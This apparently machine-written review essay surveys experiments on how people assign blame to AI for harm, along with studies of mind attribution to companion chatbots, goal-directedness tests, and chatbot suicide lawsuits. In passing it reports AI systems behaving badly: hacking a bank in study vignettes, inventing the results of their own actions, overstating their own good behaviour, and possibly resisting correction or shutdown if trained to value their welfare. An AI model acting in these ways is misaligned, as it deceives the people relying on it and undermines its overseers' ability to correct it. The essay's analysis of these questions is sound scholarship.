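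Participants may also have seen less difference between the stories than the researchers intended. Henry had just told the AI that he wanted money, so a reader could think that the AI was still acting on his wish. Participants' blame of Henry stayed at about 50 even though he no longer asked the AI to do anything. Carro and Lagnado didn't directly measure how much control participants thought each party had, so they can't rule this out.

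The flat result would also make sense if people blame whoever decides to commit the crime. A salesman who commits fraud to meet his employer's target is about as guilty as one who commits it to meet a target he set himself. On this view there is a sensible threshold, which the AI crosses when it chooses to hack a bank, since wanting money is innocent. This seems to me the natural way to read a question about blame, but it would make blame ratings a poor guide to danger, because a system that takes shortcuts would get the same rating as one with ambitions of its own.

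*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) found no such plateau. Its 300 participants, aged 18 to 35, read about a legal decision that turned out to be wrong. The AI either organised documents, drafted a recommendation that a human reviewer could inspect and reject, or did most of the analysis and left the reviewer to look for obvious procedural errors. As the AI's role grew, ratings of its responsibility on a 7-point scale rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then to 4.76, while ratings of the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then to 3.87.

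The two studies are compatible, because Liu and Li's AI never set a goal. Each step in their study moved more of the harmful decision from the person to the AI. But each step also changed the AI's function, the reviewer's authority and the chance to intervene together, so it is unclear which of these mattered. Taken together, the two studies suggest that people base blame more on who made the harmful decision than on who first wanted the result.

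### The same act by a person and by an AI

In Study 3, Carro and Lagnado had the AI give the instructions and Henry carry them out. Participants gave a blame rating of 94 to a person who chose to hack the bank and 74 to an AI that made the same choice. A person who only asked for money received 50, and an AI that did so received 26. When the instruction was to hack the bank, Henry received 87 whether he gave the order or obeyed it, while the AI received 57 for giving it and 47 for obeying it.

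Obeying an order therefore excused the AI much more than it excused Henry. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse and see an AI as bound by its instructions. That is partly a belief about what AI systems can do, and it may be out of date. Developers build in safeguards against dangerous hacking, and OpenAI had to loosen its own for its July test. If an AI carries out an order to do such hacking, it is reasonable to ask the people who designed its safeguards why those safeguards didn't stop it.

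Participants weren't randomly assigned to read about a human hacker or an AI, which weakens the comparison. Study 3 used new participants, who were on average seven years older than those in Study 2. The story about the AI is also strange, since the AI wants the money for its own political campaign.

### A negligent developer and an AI in two parts

Study 4 added the company that developed the AI to the scenario. In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, the company had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where Henry asked only for money, the company had failed to do enough security testing, and Henry went grocery shopping while the AI worked.

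When Henry asked only for money, participants blamed the developer most (82), then the AI (68), then Henry (36). The gap between the developer and the AI was statistically significant. (The paper's written results for Study 4 mistakenly repeat those of Study 5, and a line in its discussion seems to rank the AI above the developer, but its tables clearly show the developer ranked higher.) When Henry ordered the hacking, participants blamed him somewhat more (88) than the developer (78).

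Participants blamed the developer about equally whether it had ignored a warning or hadn't tested enough. They gave a higher foreseeability rating to the developer that had seen the warning (81) than to the one that hadn't tested enough (62). They evidently noticed what each developer knew, but they seem to have regarded inadequate testing as no better than ignoring a warning.

Carro and Lagnado also report that adding the developer lowered Henry's blame from 50 in Study 2 to 36 in Study 4 and left the AI's almost unchanged. But in Study 2, Henry wanted the money for a political campaign, a detail that Study 4 left out. Study 1 is a closer match because it also left out this detail, and Henry's blame there was 45. With samples of 50 and 78, a fall from 45 to 36 could easily be due to chance.

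Study 5 described the AI as a language model that turned Henry's request into steps and a tool that carried them out. When Henry asked only for money, participants blamed the tool more than the model (79 against 70). This is odd as an account of the technology, because the tool was following the model's plan. However, in the story the tool took customers' credentials "autonomously", and participants may have been responding to that word.

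Henry's rating was also much lower, at 28, when the AI was split. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, even when 28 is compared with the 45 in Study 1. Henry did the same thing in both stories. If the description caused the difference, rather than the change of participants, Henry's blame fails the cue test, and a defendant could benefit just by describing an AI product as several components.

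### Labels, hobbies and sophistication

*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2024) tested whether people blame equipment more for an accident when it is called an "autonomous robot" rather than a "machine". The experiments used 24 stories about accidents, such as one in which a worker at a car plant is impaled on a metal rod. No story assigned blame, and each came in two versions that differed only in what the equipment was called. In Study 1, 145 participants each read eight stories. They blamed the robots 0.29 points more than the machines on a 7-point scale, and also credited them with more agency. In Study 2, with 143 participants, the difference in blame was 0.35 points.

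These differences are small, at about 5% or 6% of the scale's range. Whether they are errors depends on how one reads the label. "Autonomous" conveys that the equipment can act without a person, which could be relevant to an accident. But the stories didn't describe any choice the robot made, and either label could apply to many industrial machines.

Dawtry and Callan's third study comes closer to varying capability. In it, 282 people read about an armed military robot that fires its gun in unclear circumstances during a raid, after which a civilian girl dies. One group read that the robot had advanced sensors, recognition and navigation and needed less human oversight, while the other read about a simpler model. Participants blamed the sophisticated robot more, 3.53 against 2.95, a modest difference of about 10% of the scale's range. The descriptions differed in both the robot's abilities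 and its independence, so it is unclear which of these participants were responding to.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested a less ambiguous cue. In Study 2, 163 participants read about AI systems that did something wrong, such as giving people of high status priority for COVID-19 vaccines. For some participants, the vaccine system was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee and hiking and has a dog. Participants blamed the AI 0.66 points more on a 7-point scale when it had such a description. Having a dog has no bearing on how an AI allocates vaccines, so these ratings fail the cue test.

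Joo also found signs that describing an AI as human-like reduces the blame on the company behind it, but only when participants had to divide a fixed 100% of the responsibility. In Study 1, 180 people divided responsibility this way for several real-life incidents. For each extra point of mind they perceived in the AI, on a 7-point scale, they assigned about 4 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and 3 fewer to the company. In Study 2, participants rated each party separately, and the company's blame did not fall.

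In Study 3, which returned to the fixed total, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a small child. When the AI was called Tony and played the guitar, participants assigned more responsibility to it and less to the company. Both results only just passed a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in one direction and is easier to pass than the usual two-tailed test. The story also described Tony as able to make intentional decisions, which bears more directly on responsibility than a name or hobby does.

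The finding results partly from using a fixed total, since any extra responsibility assigned to the AI has to be taken from somebody else. But juries in many injury cases also have to divide fault this way, so the format isn't unrealistic.

### Whether people mean it literally

People who blame a robot might be using a figure of speech, as when they blame the weather. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tried to find out whether they mean it literally by asking about the robot's state of mind. Their 513 US participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the story, Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot that "can make its own decisions". Jarvis knows about the pollution in half the stories. Separately, in half the stories a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, and in the other half rain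 dilutes the fertiliser and no one is harmed.

Knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame for all three kinds of agent. Participants attributed similar levels of knowledge to the human, the company and the robot. They tended to disagree that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, to a similar degree for all three.

The researchers then asked how far participants agreed with four statements: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. If people speak of a robot's knowledge only figuratively, they should prefer the more cautious wordings for the robot but not for the human. Participants did not show this pattern, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people literally attribute knowledge to robots.

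That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Participants didn't have to choose between the statements, so someone who thought the robot merely stored information could agree with all four. Half of the participants had also just read the sentence "Jarvis knows this". The experiment shows that people accept the word "know" for a robot when a story uses it, but not that they would choose it themselves.

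Stuart and Kneer also found, unexpectedly, that when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, and less than a robot that took the same risk and caused no harm. The researchers suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who can answer for the damage. This is plausible, but the evidence that harm lowered the robot's blame is borderline. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew of the danger and not significant when it didn't.

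### Why the results conflict

Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI less than a human for the same act, and Stuart and Kneer's participants did the same when the act caused harm. Other experiments find no difference. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025) asked 298 people about a patient who harms herself some hours after talking to an AI or a human therapist. The therapist was supportive, followed a script or was uncaring. Participants blamed less empathetic therapists more, but at each level of empathy they blamed the AI and the human about equally. With only about 50 people per story, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

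When the therapist followed a script or was uncaring, participants thought the AI was less able than the human to foresee the outcome, but they blamed it just as much. Qiao and colleagues interpret this as a possible bias against AI. Another explanation is that some of the blame participants gave the AI was meant for its developer. They blamed an uncaring human therapist much more than the trainer who supervised him, but they didn't blame an AI therapist much more than its developer.

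In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied cases in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm. Across three studies of driving, medicine and military decisions, with 628 participants, people blamed whichever party had broken a rule. This effect was equally large for humans and machines. In the third study, more blame for one party meant less for the other.

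Part of the conflict comes from what the AI does in each story. Meier and colleagues gave the machine as much independence as the human, so no order could excuse what it did. In Carro and Lagnado's study, the largest difference between a human and an AI, 40 points, appeared when both were obeying an order. Readers may treat a machine as a person's equal when it acts alone but as a tool when someone directs it.

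The number of parties and the form of the question also affect whom people blame. Stuart and Kneer asked about one agent, whereas Qiao and colleagues asked about three. *The Double Standard of Ownership* suggests that if a story offers only one possible culprit, people who want to blame someone may blame that one. It also notes that people generally blame artificial agents less than humans but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers, so blame depends on the setting too. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test the same story with one party and with several, and to compare rating each party separately with dividing a fixed total of blame.

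### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have long worried about a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous system does. In Stuart and Kneer's account of the argument, the owner, user and programmer may have intended no wrong, had no knowledge that the system would do it, and had no control over the system once it was running. The system itself seems unsuitable to blame, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that people typically baulk at holding such a system morally responsible. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus replied that a user who knowingly takes a risk is responsible for what follows.

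Sparrow's remark about what people do looks wrong, since participants in most of these experiments gave the AI substantial blame. Carro and Lagnado go further and argue that their results run counter to the responsibility gap itself, because people still held the developer responsible when the AI chose the crime.

The developer in these scenarios had either ignored a warning or skipped tests that might have prevented the hacking, so it was plainly at fault and there was no responsibility gap to test. The harder case is a developer that ran every test it reasonably could and whose system still caused harm. If participants also gave that developer a blame rating of 80, this would show that people don't feel a gap, but philosophers could still ask whether the blame is fair.

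Dawtry and Callan better test the prediction that people will excuse the humans in charge as machines become more autonomous. Participants blamed a safety manager equally whether a robot or a machine caused the accident. They also blamed the military robot's officer and operator about as much when the robot was sophisticated as when it was simple, and in both cases more than the robot. Participants did hold the reviewer in Liu and Li's story less responsible as the AI did more, but the reviewer also had a much smaller part in the decision. People seem to excuse someone who had less power over the outcome, but not merely because an autonomous machine was involved.

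### Scapegoating or useful information

Even if people blame the right humans, also blaming the machine could help those humans escape responsibility. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may rationalise a harmful outcome by saying "the system decided". In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in PNAS, Killoran and Park (2026) describe how social scientists have traditionally seen such blame as scapegoating, which protects powerful people and institutions by directing anger at a weaker target.

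The experiments only partly support the worry that companies can use AI as a scapegoat. Joo found that participants held the company less responsible when they had to divide a fixed total of responsibility, but still more responsible than the AI. Dawtry and Callan found that people could blame a robot more without blaming its managers less. Scapegoating is therefore most likely where an institution has to allocate shares of fault, or where a company can persuade investigators to look only at the machine.

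Killoran and Park agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, but they argue that blame directed at it contains information about what went wrong. They distinguish three kinds of complaint. "I don't know how it works" suggests the system is too opaque. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests people have lost control they ought to have. "The AI is unethical" suggests the outcome broke a norm that people care about. An investigator could use these complaints to decide whether to look first at the system's explanations, at staff's power to overrule it, or at the decision to use it at all.

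Killoran and Park illustrate the problem with a lawsuit against the US health insurer UnitedHealth. The families of deceased patients allege that the company used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. A complaint that the algorithm overruled a doctor would be a good reason to ask what those reviewers did, even though the algorithm can't be held responsible.

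This is a sensible use of complaints, but Killoran and Park don't test whether each kind of complaint points to the failure they associate with it. Joo's result is also a reason for caution, because if giving an AI a name and a dog makes people blame it more, the amount of blame partly reflects how the company presented its product. People's descriptions of what went wrong are probably more informative than how angry they are with the machine.

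### From ratings to verdicts

All these experiments used invented or adapted stories, and most used online participants from the US or the UK. The stories also state as fact something that people dispute in real cases. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI decided "autonomously" to hack the bank, whereas after the July intrusion into Hugging Face, commentators disagreed about whether the models had acted on their own. Someone who has to reach that conclusion from technical evidence and opposing lawyers' arguments may judge differently from someone who reads it in a story.

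A rating also has no consequences for the participant or anyone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, came closer to a trial by having 199 US participants act as jurors. They first taught participants what counts as legal fault, including lack of care and foreseeability. For each of two stories, participants then divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. In one story, criminals use a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. Only 36% of the mock jurors assigned the AI any fault, so most people may not blame the AI when they have to apply a legal standard.

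The researchers then told participants that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the company.

Such a shift can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose the victim has lost $100,000 and five percentage points of fault move from the AI to the victim. Where the law reduces compensation in proportion to fault, the victim's compensation falls by $5,000. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any fault receives nothing.

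Nguyen, Xu and colleagues propose that a victim should be able to collect the full compensation due from any company or user that carelessly deployed or used the AI. This would help when a juror has shifted the AI's fault to a user who can't pay, because the victim could collect from the company instead. It wouldn't restore the $5,000, since the court would still subtract the victim's own share of fault from the total. To prevent that loss, a court would have to ensure that jurors don't treat the victim as more careless merely because they can no longer assign fault to the AI.

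## Companion chatbots and the attribution of mind and intention

People who use chatbots for company judge whether a chatbot has a mind from their conversations with it, rather than from a story that tells them what the system decided. Companies can influence these judgments by choosing whether to present a model as software or as a friend.

### One model presented in three ways

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to four groups in November 2024. Three groups each watched a different video about language models, all under five minutes long, and the fourth watched no video. The videos gave the same account of how the models learn from data, but each added a message based on one of Dennett's three stances. The machine video explained how a model produces text, the tool video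 explained which tasks it suits, and the companion video described language models as potential social companions with agency and intentions.

Participants then rated how far language models possess forty mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers used factor analysis to sort the capacities into three categories. The average ratings were:

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
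|---|---|---|
| All forty | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as self-awareness and free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by 0.53 points each, about 9% of the scale's range, and left the physiological ratings unchanged. The machine and tool videos did not change people's views of the models' mental capacities, but they affected other attitudes. For example, people who watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than people who watched the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31).

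The models were the same for every group, so these ratings fail the cue test. The companion video was arguably more than a cue, because it told viewers that language models have some of these capacities, and they could reasonably learn from that. But the effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers apparently inferred further abilities from the general idea of a companion. Their average emotional rating was still near the bottom of the scale, so the video did not persuade most of them that chatbots have feelings.

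"Having intentions" fell into the emotional category with free will and self-awareness, rather than the cognitive category with reasoning. So, as in Weisman and colleagues' studies, people who give a model a low rating for intentions may not be denying that it pursues goals.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had a similar effect. But the average cognitive rating across all groups fell from 5.58 to 5.22, even though the best models had improved over those nine months. If opinion really changed, people attributed less ability to the models as their measured ability rose. The drop could also reflect a difference between the samples, because the researchers screened the new participants by how often they used chatbots instead of by what they knew about AI.

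In the second experiment, participants also answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious chatbot called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and this hardly varied with the video they had watched. The machine video did make people more careful when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had watched it agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. A message can evidently change what people say about a chatbot's mind without much changing how much they rely on it for facts. It is unknown whether the same holds for emotional reliance, because participants did not ask Theta for comfort.

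Both experiments recruited participants through Prolific. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found substantial differences between a Prolific sample and a nationally representative one. Random assignment still makes the comparison between videos fair, but the average ratings may differ from those of Americans in general.

### How many people attribute feelings to chatbots

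Survey figures differ widely, largely because the questions differ. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that one in five US adults in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative US sample attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more.

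For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They asked some respondents how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from a point of view. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. These results are consistent with Colombatto and Fleming's, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels anything might well choose a rating just above zero when asked how much it experiences.

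Dreksler and colleagues also asked which tasks an AI could do at a human level without subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI would need such experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, but there was no task on the list that most researchers thought required it. A person who holds the public's view and then receives good counselling from a chatbot has to conclude either that the chatbot feels or that what it provides isn't really counselling. People may therefore attribute feeling to chatbots more as chatbots improve, even if better performance is no evidence of feeling.

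The most detailed recent figures come from *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026). Rainie and Husser found in May 2026 that 27% of US adults online used AI for emotional or social purposes, and questioned 1,000 of these companion users. Of those questioned, 60% agreed that AI can think and reason, and 42% that it makes moral judgements, while 36% agreed and 35% disagreed that it cares about their well-being. Elon University (2026), whose researchers ran the survey, reports that 31% considered their chatbot a friend.

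These percentages apply only to companion users. If 36% of them think AI cares about them, that is about 10% of adults online (0.36 × 0.27). The true share could be higher, because the researchers didn't ask anyone else.

Among companion users, 45% of those under 45 believed that AI cares, compared with 19% of older users. The belief was also more common among heavy users (53%) than light users (12%), and among people with little social contact (46%) than those with a lot (30%). The survey doesn't show whether heavy use leads people to believe a chatbot cares or whether people who believe it cares use it more often.

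The pattern was different for the survey's closest question about intention, which asked whether AI ever seemed to want to keep respondents talking. Overall, 27% said yes, with only small differences between light users (20%), moderate users (29%) and heavy users (27%). Respondents who said yes may have been judging the product as much as a mind, since a company can design a chatbot to prolong conversations. In that case, it would be reasonable to attribute the aim to the company.

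It is also unclear how literally people mean these answers. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that a person can call a chatbot conscious without believing it. People who agree that "AI cares about my well-being" may mean only that its replies are considerate, in which case they are not mistaken about the system.

### Testing whether a model pursues a goal

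Researchers can't check directly whether a chatbot cares about anyone, but they can test whether a model uses its abilities in pursuit of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, call this goal-directedness and separate it from ability. A weak model that does its best is fully goal-directed even if it fails, and a strong model that doesn't bother is not. They calculate

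goal-directedness = (*A* − *B*) / (*C* − *B*),

where *A* is the model's average result, *B* is the average result of acting at random, and *C* is the result the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one any number of times, but every measurement contains a random error. To estimate *C*, the researchers first asked the model only to find the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated many towers, choosing the blocks with errors of that size.

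Suppose stacking two of four blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and always choosing the tallest two gives 17 cm. If a model's measuring skill should give it 16.8 cm but its towers average 15.9 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.9/1.8, or 0.5. If its towers averaged 16.8 cm, it would score 1, despite falling short of a perfect result.

Most of the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested were not fully goal-directed. These models measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the difference somewhat but did not eliminate it. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait.

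The test supports saying that a model is trying, to a greater or lesser degree, to do what someone asked, but it doesn't show that the model has any goal of its own. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have given the models other aims, such as keeping answers short, and a low score could come from pursuing those. The scores don't describe today's leading systems, because the team queried the models in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions.

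Behaviour alone can also suggest the wrong goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, navigate to a marked square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly affect its performance, which is good evidence that it was heading for the square rather than repeating a familiar pattern of moves. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key first in every trial. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key, so an observer who saw only those moves might conclude that it wanted the key.

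Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained separate programs to read information from the model's internal activity. From this they recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This supports attributing intention to the model in a richer sense, in which a system represents a goal and acts on that representation. So far the evidence comes from one small model in a very simple world.

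*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) offered twenty models a choice of tasks and had them perform the ones they chose. All twenty had similar preferences and tended to avoid tasks involving uncomfortable truths. However, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that models did not work to satisfy their preferences, though it didn't test the latest frontier models. Choosing one option over another is weaker evidence of wanting it than working to get it.

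When models had to set their own goals in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), most favoured easier goals than people did and repeated the same choice more often. An observer who predicts a model's choices by imagining a person in its place will therefore often be wrong.

### Whether a model's statements predict its behaviour

Users of a companion chatbot must judge it mainly by what it says. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether what models say about themselves is informative. They asked each model to predict how often it would do certain things, such as give up a correct answer when a user objects, and compared the predictions with measured behaviour in nine evaluations. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 means predicted and actual rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means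 they are unrelated.

When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions and their own behaviour was 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked about as well (0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves matched a given model's behaviour better (0.35). The predictions seem to reflect a rough general pattern of how AI assistants behave, with no special information about the model making them. Leading models from three companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at predicting themselves than smaller ones.

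The models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points on average. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, although it sometimes did. Giving in to pressure matters to companion users, 35% of whom told Rainie and Husser that AI seemed to agree with them too much.

Blandfort and Pawar's results are evidence against treating a chatbot's promise as a statement of intention, meaning a plan that will guide what it does. Models may still have stable tendencies, since on some evaluations they differed from each other in consistent ways, but their own statements did not reveal those differences. Asking a chatbot whether it will support a distressed user is therefore nearly useless, and one has to test it with conversations like that user's to find out.

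None of these tests measures feeling. A system could pursue a goal efficiently without feeling anything, and an animal may be in pain without having a plan. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It uses classifiers to check whether models that deny being sentient also "believe" the denial internally, and the results indicated that the denials were sincere. But even a sincere belief doesn't establish whether a model is sentient, because a model could learn from human text to believe that it is, or that it isn't, without having any experience to report.

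### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that nothing in this process is a choice or a commitment, so language models can't be morally responsible for what they produce.

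Keshet starts from the premise that only an agent that makes commitments and can answer for them is morally responsible. For example, a person can be blamed for deliberately deceiving someone but not for causing harm during an epileptic seizure. On this account, commitment requires the ability to treat an action as one's own and thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, which Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet holds that the same is true of a language model's text, and that the model can defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another without being committed to either view.

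Keshet is right that randomness doesn't amount to free choice. But a defender of machine agency can look for the choice in how the model calculates probabilities, before the random step. If a model gives one answer a probability of 99%, sampling contributes almost nothing. If there is anything like deliberation, it would have to be in the calculation that produced the 99%.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, whether in a brain or in a computer. On their view, describing a model as a statistical mapping from inputs to outputs doesn't rule out that it deliberates, just as describing a brain as cells exchanging signals doesn't rule out that a person does. Keshet replies that even the right organisation would not make a system's states meaningful to the system. This reply assumes what functionalists deny, that meaning requires something beyond organisation.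 Functionalism is also contested, and critics such as the philosopher John Searle argue that no amount of symbol manipulation produces understanding. Even if functionalism is true, we would still need evidence that current models have the right organisation. Arghal and colleagues' map of a grid is a small piece of that evidence.

Defenders of the intentional stance reject the distinction between intrinsic and derived meaning. Keshet answers that the stance is only a useful way of predicting behaviour. This is close to Dennett's 1971 position, but it assumes without argument that his stronger 1981 position is false. The 1981 position depends on the disputed premise that predictive success is enough for belief. Even if that premise is right, it doesn't show that a system can be blamed, because a chess computer can have beliefs in Dennett's sense without being answerable for its moves.

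Keshet's factual account of training is out of date. Keshet writes that models learn solely by predicting the next token of human text, and that developers use sampling only after training. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. This can make a model's behaviour depend on results, which weakens the claim that its outputs reflect only patterns in language. Reinforcement learning doesn't refute the claim about intrinsic meaning, and it is hard to see what test could, since Keshet could describe any successful behaviour as a simulation.

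Keshet concludes that designers, deployers and users remain responsible. One can accept this without settling the dispute about meaning, as plaintiffs have done in court.

### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with the app's characters. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California state court over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT.

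Both suits rely mainly on the law of defective products. In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the company's design made the product unreasonably dangerous. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company didn't tell users about a danger it knew of or should have known of. The plaintiffs bring these claims partly under strict liability, which doesn't require proof that the company was careless, and partly as negligence, which does. Neither claim requires a court to find that the chatbot intended anything. The chatbot's messages are evidence of how the product performed.

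Garcia's complaint treated human-like design as part of the danger. It alleged that the characters presented themselves as real people and that the app lacked adequate age checks and protections for children. On this account, a user's belief that a chatbot has a mind helps explain the harm, and the question for the court is whether the company should have foreseen that belief and its possible consequences. Chen and colleagues' experiment gives such a claim limited support. Presenting a model as a companion made adults attribute somewhat more mind to it, but the experiment did not show that this makes teenagers dependent on the model or puts them at risk.

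Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the suit. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. That distinction will be difficult to apply to a chatbot, because its design affects users mostly through what it writes. In January 2026, Garcia, Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google told the court that they had agreed to settle. The ruling therefore remains a trial judge's early decision, which doesn't bind other courts, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

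The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm but that nothing ended the conversations. Capability matters here because, if a system could detect the danger, it is easier to argue that a safer design was available and that the company could have foreseen the harm. In October 2025, the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards, which puts the company's intention at issue but still not the chatbot's. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied liability, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. At that time, no court had decided whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused the death.

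### Anthropic's ban on cruelty and Suleyman's objection

The suits concern harm to users, but there is also a public dispute about whether users could harm the models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, which took effect on 12 November. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026), the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, and research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake, and it doesn't claim that they suffer. The case for the ban is therefore precautionary. If there is some chance that the models can be harmed, and avoiding needless cruelty is only a slight burden on users, the rule may be worthwhile even if the models turn out to be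 incapable of being harmed.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. Dreksler and colleagues report that in 2025 he called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026) describes another objection, that models will be very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters.

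That objection doesn't depend on whether models feel anything. It is a prediction about how models tend to behave, and developers could test it by training two models that differ only in whether they are taught that their welfare matters, then comparing how often each resists correction or shutdown. It also applies more directly to what developers teach their models than to a rule about how customers behave. Later models may learn about such a rule from their training data, but a company could adopt one without training its models to value their own welfare.

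The ban on cruelty to the chatbot might also lead users to think that it can suffer, much as the companion video led viewers to attribute more emotional capacities to language models. Anthropic could reduce this risk by stating its uncertainty wherever it states the rule.

Most people seem to set a higher bar for giving AI moral consideration than Anthropic does. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents how confident they would have to be that an AI has subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among the public and 65% among AI researchers, far above the 5% and 1% probabilities they gave that AI systems had such experience in 2024. A lower bar is easier to defend for a rule that only prohibits extreme cruelty by users than for one that would, for example, stop a company from retraining or deleting a model that behaved dangerously.

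## How people and copyright law judge AI poems and pictures

A reader who calls a poem creative may be judging the text or its presumed author. Experimenters can separate the two judgements by showing people the same work credited to different authors. Copyright law also separates them, because protection depends on who made a picture, regardless of its quality.

### Poems and pictures without labels

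In experiments described in Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked 1,634 people to judge whether a human or AI wrote each of ten poems. Five were by a famous poet, such as Emily Dickinson or T. S. Eliot, and ChatGPT-3.5 had written the other five in that poet's style. Participants were right about 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. With more than 16,000 judgements, a gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Participants apparently noticed a difference between the two kinds of poem but misinterpreted it. They complained more often that the human poems didn't make sense, and some took this as a sign that a machine had written them.

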